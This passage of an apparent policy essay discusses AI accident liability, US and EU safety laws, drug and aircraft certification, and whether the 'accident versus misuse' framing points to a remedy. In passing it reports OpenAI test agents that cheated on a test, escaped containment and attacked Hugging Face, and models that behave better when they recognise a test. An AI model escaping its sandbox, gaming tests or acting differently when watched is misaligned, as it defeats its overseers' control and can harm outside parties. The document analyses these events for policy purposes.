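American courts have decided much less. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide. The companies argued that product liability does not apply because a chatbot is a service. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the claims proceed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court decided the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The case settled before the court reached the merits, so it will not resolve the disagreement.

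OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT is not a product. This was one ground it gave in October 2026 when it asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026).

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve suits, including the Raines', against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. If a case reaches trial, lawyers could obtain internal records that show whether a rival's release shortened OpenAI's tests.

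Most of these suits concern harm to ChatGPT's own users, but one concerns a third party. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing in state court and his in federal court. In April 2026 a judge let the federal case continue despite the state one (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

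A recent case against social media companies may help people who sue AI companies. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and in June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict because the harm came from the design of the product, regardless of the content on it. Meta plans to appeal. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that plaintiffs in AI cases will make similar arguments.

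In late September 2026 a California nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition law, The Indian Express reports. The same week, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that an outside group had approved. Such an order would take effect before any further accident and would not depend on how much OpenAI could pay, but a judge would have to decide what counts as adequate safety.

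## Regulation: required tests, audits and incident reports

A regulator can decide in advance, and for every company at once, what counts as adequate safety, which the judge in Florida's case against OpenAI cannot do. When companies are racing each other, rules that bind all of them also mean that each loses less ground to its competitors by taking precautions.

### The invented example with a common rule

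In the invented example, testing alone costs a firm $40 million, mostly in sales lost to a rival that skips the tests. If the law makes both firms test, neither loses those sales. Testing then costs each firm $10 million, and both end up $5 million better off than if neither had tested. A firm that cares only about profit and would never test alone could therefore sensibly lobby for a law that requires both firms to test.

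Once the law passes, each firm also has a reason to break it, since skipping the tests while the rival obeys still earns $25 million more than testing. To deter this, the expected fine must exceed $25 million. If regulators catch one violation in four, the fine itself must exceed $100 million.

### What drug and aircraft regulators check

Askell and colleagues partly credit regulation for drug makers not racing to the bottom on safety. But they admit that some unidentified factor might discourage such races, and that it might apply equally to AI.

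The history of American drug law suggests that much of the improvement in drug safety came from regulation. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without checking whether it was safe, killing more than 100 people. No law required a safety test until Congress passed one the following year.

A drug company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results before it tests a new drug on people, and the FDA then has 30 days to block the trial. Trials usually start with dozens of people and end with hundreds or thousands, often with a comparison group that gets a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA's reviewers then analyse the data themselves, inspect factories and some trial sites, and decide whether the company may sell the drug and what the label must say. After approval, the company has 15 days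 to report any serious and unexpected side effect it learns of.

Aircraft makers also need approval before they sell a new design. The manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree on which standards apply and how the company will show that the design meets each one, for example by calculation or flight test. Under FAA guidance for large airliners, a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for that directly, since it would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of parts and design the aircraft so that no single failure can bring it down.

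The FAA lacks the staff to check all of this, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how that can go wrong. Boeing launched it in 2011 to compete with Airbus's more efficient A320neo. New engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but key FAA staff did not know how much more powerful the software had become. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

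Between the crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus and the FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees had contributed to the disaster. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software.

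So commercial pressure can defeat even an experienced regulator when the company supplies most of the evidence. The 737 MAX case is weaker evidence against certification itself, because fatal crashes of new airliners are rare. The FAA also had the power to ground every 737 MAX in the country, which it did for 20 months, and no American AI regulator has an equivalent power.

### Publishing, testing and auditing

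AI laws impose three different duties. Suppose a developer worries that its shopping agent will make unapproved purchases. A duty to publish requires it to tell the public how it handles that risk, which it could do without testing the agent. A duty to test requires it to run the agent through shopping tasks and count the failures. A duty to undergo an independent audit requires it to let an outsider check that it ran the tests and reported the results honestly.

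*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the main laws as they stood in June 2026. The table also includes the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
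| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess the model's risks | Yes, including by model evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent evaluation or audit | Under the code, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |

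The EU's code exempts developers from using outside evaluators if their model is similar to one already considered safe, or if they cannot find suitable experts.

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law lets developers choose their own tests and requires them to follow the policies they publish. Had it been in force when OpenAI stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned models in 2025, OpenAI would have had to publish and justify the change but could still have made it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do and so levels the playing field. Even so, the law helps in a race, because a company that keeps its promises is at less of a disadvantage against competitors that would otherwise break theirs.

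California went a little further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that create a state framework for independent AI auditing, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The federal government has no comparable requirement. CSIS reports that in 2026 the White House considered a mandatory review of the most capable models, after Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of software vulnerabilities, but chose a voluntary programme in June. An executive order from December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the state rules may not last.

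### Fines large and small

Developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under EU law since 2 August 2025, and the EU has been able to fine them for breaches since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale.

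For a company with $20 billion in turnover, a 3% fine is $600 million. That would deter a firm in the invented example from skipping a required test if regulators caught more than one in 24 violations.

The American fines are much smaller. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even if California always caught the firm in the example breaking a testing promise in its published policy, a $1 million fine would leave the firm $24 million better off. The state would have to find 25 violations to wipe out that gain. A public finding that a company broke the law might cost it more in lost customers than in fines, but only if someone discovers the violation.

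*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to do that. California has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules, but says California still needs stronger evaluators and fuller incident reports.

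### Enforcement after the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, an early test of these laws. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the agents injured nobody. A month after the attack became public, OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says the company wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other organisations' systems.

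The EU's rules fit the attack better, because their list of serious incidents includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days. But lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said it does not, unless the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the law applies to a badly contained test only after the containment has failed. The companies may challenge this interpretation in court.

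Enforcement so far has consisted mostly of asking companies for information. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She described information requests as a first step that could lead to an investigation, although Punto Informatico already calls the inquiry one. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in late November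 to back full enforcement.

Virkkunen also said that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report incidents is therefore only as effective as the developer's monitoring. OpenAI discovered the intrusion into its systems three days after Hugging Face announced the attack, so a duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would not have helped Hugging Face.

### A rule can require only what someone can measure

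Suppose a law requires an agent to complete 300 shopping tasks without an unapproved purchase. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks has a 5% chance of passing. The chance rises to 74% for an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks and 97% for one that fails once in 10,000. The test keeps most of the worst agents off the market but does little to distinguish an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks from one that is ten times safer.

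The law also has to limit retries. If the developer of the worst agent can resubmit it more or less unchanged, as Anthropic's automated researchers sometimes did with their models, the agent has an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

More trials would fix the first problem, but they would not solve the problem of a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Drug trials avoid this problem because drugs cannot detect that they are being tested. If a law had required Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have complied in full, and the results would have been just as inconclusive. Aircraft regulators can require a failure rate that nobody can test directly, because engineers can calculate it from how often parts fail and how the failures combine. Nobody can yet do the same calculation for a neural network.

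Lawmakers deal with this partly by basing rules on the computing power used to train a model, which is easier to measure. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counts three models above the higher threshold in May 2026 and about 15 between the two. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers often keep their training compute secret. Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger. When Newsom vetoed California's stricter SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The EU's AI Office can extend the strictest duties to a smaller model that it judges risky, but it then has to assess the danger directly.

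Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who cannot assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient. Safety research gives regulators tests worth requiring, as well as giving developers better methods, so a country that funds only inspectors will end up enforcing weak tests. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is sensible while risk is poorly measured, provided somebody checks what developers publish.

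### Safety cases

Regulators can also ask a developer to argue that its system is safe, instead of setting a fixed test. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for developing a model as well as deploying it, so a regulator could demand one before a developer starts or continues training.

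Requiring a safety case might have changed OpenAI's July cybersecurity tests. The safety case would have claimed that the agents could not harm anyone outside the company. It might have rested on three claims: the agents could not reach the internet, they could not work together, and monitors would raise an alarm in time. What staff noticed in late May undermined the first two claims, and the gap in OpenAI's monitoring undermined the third. If OpenAI had needed a valid safety case to continue, someone would have had to repair the argument or stop the tests.

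But the developer writes the safety case and may argue for the answer it wants. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the case had assumed the plane was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. An AI safety case would need a critical reader with the time and access to check it and the authority to reject it. Even a good reader might have missed the unknown software flaw that let OpenAI's agents out.

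### Whether regulation serves the largest companies

In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says he thinks many of the leading companies' safety fears are genuine, but warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". They have a commercial reason to want strict rules, because they face competition from free or cheap open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers. One September estimate put these models only about four months behind the best closed American models.

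AI Central accuses the companies whose engineering had failed of helping to write the response to the Hugging Face attack, and of proposing audits and paperwork that they can afford more easily than open-weight developers can. It adds that none of the September proposals dealt with how developers isolate and monitor their tests. This criticism overlooks OpenAI's August request to California, which covered monitoring during evaluations and stronger internal security.

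Audits cost smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. A $5 million audit would take 1% of a year's revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.025% at one that earns $20 billion. However, the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so most possible competitors are exempt from those duties.

Industry lobbying also weakened California's SB 53, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. CSIS says that legislators added an audit requirement to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and that New York dropped one from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. If companies had wanted audits mainly to drive out small rivals, they would have had little reason to fight them. It seems more likely that they resisted the cost in 2025 and changed their minds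 in 2026 because of the incidents, public pressure or foreign competition.

Von Thun prefers public rules like the EU's to standards that companies set for themselves. But regulators, researchers and companies draw on the same few experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

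### Delayed benefits and developers outside the rule

The invented example has so far left out the cost to customers of waiting for a tested model. Required tests at both firms cost $20 million and prevent $135 million in expected harm. The rule is therefore worthwhile unless the delay costs customers more than $115 million.

Strict regulation of a very useful product might do more harm than good. In 1973 Peltzman argued that a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work had cut the number of new American drugs by more than half. Later researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes, since fewer new drugs were appearing abroad too. For AI, Tsoy finds that minimum safety levels increase safety investment, but that strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the AI provider out of the market. His analysis covers only minor accidents, so it can't be used to judge whether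 strict rules are worth these drawbacks when the danger is catastrophic.

A rule that binds only one of the two firms brings back the original problem, because that firm loses sales to the one that skips the tests. Regulators can avoid this by applying the rule to any firm that sells in their market, wherever it is based. The EU does this, so a Chinese or American company that wants European customers has to comply.

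That approach has two large gaps. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it to remove its refusals, and whoever does so may be impossible to trace. A market rule also does little about accidents that happen while a foreign developer is training or testing a model, and those accidents can affect computers in any country.

In September 2026 the legislators behind the American state laws SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said they still wanted strong government action but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

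## Whether "accident" still points to one kind of remedy

The usual division of AI risks leaves accidents to engineers, misuse to access controls and structural risk to institutions. If accidents also need liability, regulation or agreements between companies, then knowing that a harm was an accident is not enough to choose a remedy. Some writers therefore want to drop the distinction between accidents and misuse, while others think it is still useful for organising research.

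### Krueger's objection and Shah's reply

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that most existential risk from AI ("x-risk") fits neither category. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because other people will bear much of the harm. He objects to calling the result an accident because that suggests nobody could have predicted it, when the developers should have known better and some almost certainly did. "Misuse" is also wrong, in his view, because it suggests that somebody wanted the harm. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal gain.

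The law makes finer distinctions. A comment on the post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* sets out a simplified legal scale. The last column below compares it with the usual definition of an AI accident.

| Legal term | What the developer knew or wanted | Is it harm that neither developer nor user intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted the harm | No |
| Oblique intent | It knew the harm would follow as a side effect | Disputed |
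| Recklessness | It knew the harm might follow | Yes |
| Negligence | It should have known the harm might follow | Yes |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know | Yes |

Only the last row of this scale is an accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, defines accidents more broadly, as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine-learning systems. This definition covers at least three rows, because a developer can know about a danger without intending the harm. Krueger's negligent developers therefore still cause accidents in this sense.

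Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety, commented on Krueger's post that people readily assign blame for accidents involving a product. For example, they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse a company, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, pointed out that road-safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it makes a crash sound like nobody's fault.

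Krueger accepted that Shah had a good point, but worried that "accident" leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, and so to overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful. This is a better objection than the one about blame, because it concerns which remedy people choose. But nobody in the discussion had evidence, beyond their own experience, of how readers understand the word.

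Krueger also clarified that he objects mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. Steven Byrnes, who defended the word "accident", agreed that there are others. He imagined two countries at war whose AGIs do what their generals want and together kill everyone. By his definitions, this is neither an accident nor misuse.

### Causes that mix

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. It attributes the Uber crash to both incompetence and bad incentives. In a later comment, its author wrote that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mixture of all three. They no longer saw much point in sorting risks by which cause was "mostly" responsible, because it is unclear what "mostly" means.

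Krueger, by contrast, says that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. The post's reasoning suggests that such proportions make no sense if people can examine every risk from a structural perspective. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident. Better software would reduce this to 0.5%, and so would better incentives, because they would lead the company to write that software. Each change would remove 75% of the risk, so the two shares add up to 150%. The post suggests asking instead how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other remedies.

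*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) keeps separate categories but divides the risks differently. Its four sources of risk are malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and "rogue AIs" that escape control. It uses "accidental" for the organisational failures, and proposes audits, a better safety culture, layers of defence and stronger information security. For AI races, it proposes safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. It describes the rogue-AI problems as more technical and suggests research directions.

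This scheme makes institutions much harder to overlook, but real cases still fit more than one of its categories. The Hugging Face attack involved agents that cheated on a test, which fits the rogue-AI category, and staff who did not pass on warnings, which fits organisational failure. Someone who filed it under only one category would miss some of the remedies it needed. Hendrycks and colleagues also list legal liability as a remedy for malicious use, though it applies at least as well to accidents.

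Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, consider a classification of harms useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every case without being useful. They sort large-scale harms by who was accountable and what they expected. Their categories include "willful indifference", where creators foresee a harm and allow it as a side effect of seeking profit or influence, and "diffusion of responsibility", where no one is uniquely accountable.

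### Three things a category can name

A category's name can refer to the last event before the harm, the cause that would have been easiest to change, or the party best placed to act. These often differ, and writers seldom say which they mean.

The usual definition of an AI accident describes the last event, when the system did something nobody intended. An investigator can often establish this from the system's records without knowing anything about the company's finances or rivals.

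Which cause of an accident is easiest to change depends on who is asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories that treat causes roughly as things people could manipulate to change an effect. *Causalita e manipolazione* (2013) quotes a stronger view from the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who wrote in 1938 that, for each person, the cause of an event is the condition that this person can produce or prevent. On his view, an engineer may be right to name the software as the cause of an accident, while a chief executive is right to name the launch date and a legislator the lack of a rule.

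In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen notes that finding an accident's cause depends on a pragmatic rule for when to stop looking. An investigator who stops at the software will probably recommend improving it.

Car crashes show how much it can matter where the search for causes stops. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the American car industry blamed crashes on reckless drivers until Ralph Nader challenged that view in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. A driver's mistake may be the last event before a crash, but fitting seat belts is easier than making every driver careful.

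The party best placed to prevent an accident may not be the one that made the last mistake. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", roughly whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost, as Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*. A company may be able to postpone a launch more cheaply than anyone else can prevent the harm, but if it has no reason to postpone, a court or regulator has to give it one.

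Some classifications do not identify such a party. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, in order to find where to intervene. For misalignment, it names the AI system itself. That is a reasonable description of the immediate cause, but nobody can fine an AI system or require it to hire an auditor. Responsibility can be unclear even among people. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how sharing responsibility across teams and levels of management can dilute it until no single team or level is answerable.

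### Three invented cases

Suppose an AI agent manages appointments for a hospital. It mistakes an urgent scan for a duplicate booking and cancels it, and the patient's illness gets worse. Neither the developer nor the hospital wanted this, so it is an accident. Each of the following cases ends the same way.

Suppose a careful developer ran every test that experts knew of, and none could have revealed the fault. The easiest cause to change is the lack of a suitable test, and the developer is best placed to act because it has the model, the records and the engineers. This accident therefore does point to a technical remedy. But once the developer has found the fault, other developers can foresee it if somebody tells them. A duty to report incidents would therefore help prevent a second accident, though it would not have prevented the first.

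A tester found a fault before release. Repairing it would have taken two weeks and cost the firm $2 million in lost revenue. The fault's expected harm was $5 million, of which $1 million would fall on the firm and $4 million on patients. The firm had no close rival, but it had promised investors a launch date and kept to it. The easiest cause to change is the decision to release. Finding the fault sooner might have helped, but the firm already knew enough to wait. If courts made the firm pay for all the harm, it would wait, because the repair would save it $5 million and cost $2 million.

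Two firms sell agents with the same fault and the same expected harm. If only one waits for the repair, hospitals sign contracts with the other, and the delay costs the firm that waits $20 million. Even full liability, at $5 million, is too weak to make a firm wait alone. If both firms wait, neither loses customers to the other and the delay costs each of them $2 million, so full liability would be enough. The difference in timing between the firms is the easiest cause to change, and a regulator or the two firms together are best placed to change it.

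| | Last event | Easiest cause to change | Party best placed to act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | Agent cancels the scan | Lack of a test | Developer | Technical |
| Known fault, deadline | Agent cancels the scan | Decision to release | Developer's managers, if courts give them a reason | Institutional |
| Every firm ships | Agent cancels the scan | Firms' inability to wait together | Regulator, or the firms jointly | Common rule or agreement |

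The word "accident" points clearly to one kind of remedy only in the case of the careful firm, which has the malfunctioning system, lacks the knowledge to prevent the malfunction, and could act on that knowledge if it had it. In the other cases, somebody who knows only that the agent malfunctioned will probably recommend more testing, even though testing had already found the fault or could have.

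Without liability, the two firms may not find an agreement to wait attractive. If each firm bears just $1 million of the harm, waiting together costs it $2 million and saves it only $1 million. With full liability, waiting together leaves each firm $3 million better off, though each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

Better engineering can also change which remedies are needed. If research cut the repair from two weeks to two days, and the cost of delay fell in proportion, the firm with the deadline would lose only about $290,000 by waiting. That is less than its own share of the harm, so it would make the repair without any new law. Each of the competing firms would lose about $2.9 million if it waited and the others did not. That is still too much for a firm that bears $1 million of the harm, but not for one that bears all $5 million, so liability would be enough and the firms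 would need no common rule.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gives some reason to think that accidents under commercial pressure are common. He cites court reports on disasters including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. He reads these disasters as the result of organisations drifting towards an accident under competitive pressure to save costs, rather than of independent errors that happened to coincide. At Zeebrugge, people in different parts of a shipping company each tried to work more cheaply, and none could see how their decisions combined.

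But Chernobyl was a Soviet state power station with no commercial rivals, so pressure to save money or time can cause the drift even without a race.

Some accidents may fit none of the invented cases. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure without negligence or malice. For example, the hospital agent's developer might accept one cancelled routine scan as normal, then a few more each month, until one of the cancelled scans was urgent. No one would have decided to release a dangerous product, and no competitor would have been close. Staff who had grown used to each small change might miss the drift, though an outsider might notice it by comparing this month's standards with last year's.

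### What the old categories are good for

The hospital agent needs the same repair whether the firm was careful, hurried or unable to slow down because of its competitors. Someone has to work out why the agent confuses urgent scans with duplicates. Stopping a hacker from using it to steal medical records requires different skills. It therefore makes sense to divide research by the last event before the harm, although this doesn't settle who should pay for the research or make companies use it.

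Another commenter on Krueger's post, zeshen, defended the categories with an example about guns. If an actor mistakes a real gun for a prop, better safety protocols may help. School shootings may call for legislation and security, and wars for better international relations. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike guns. But the example supports part of his case, because a safety protocol for a film set is a rule for people, and the gun works as its maker intended.

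Byrnes had a more practical reason to keep a word for unintended harm. He found that newcomers who heard about AI killing everyone tended to assume somebody told it to, even after he repeatedly explained otherwise. Rob Bensinger warned against replacing "accident risk" with "recklessness risk", because researchers who do not feel reckless might conclude that the problem has nothing to do with them. Bensinger would also call it an accident if a would-be dictator built an AI and lost control of it, since the dictator's plans would no longer affect the outcome.

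Shah and colleagues likewise say that their risk areas can overlap and do not cover everything, and that a scenario that mixes several areas will usually need remedies from each. They also expect technical research to help with structural risks. For instance, if developers can train a model to meet almost any standard, governments can regulate it with standards too vague to write as computer code.

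Kroll and colleagues are less comfortable with this division of labour because, they argue, many technical approaches to AI safety shift responsibility onto front-line developers or the product's users. That can happen if a government treats the research category as a complete policy. To choose a remedy for the hospital accident, a legislator would also have to find out whether the developer knew of the fault and what it would have lost to its rivals by waiting.
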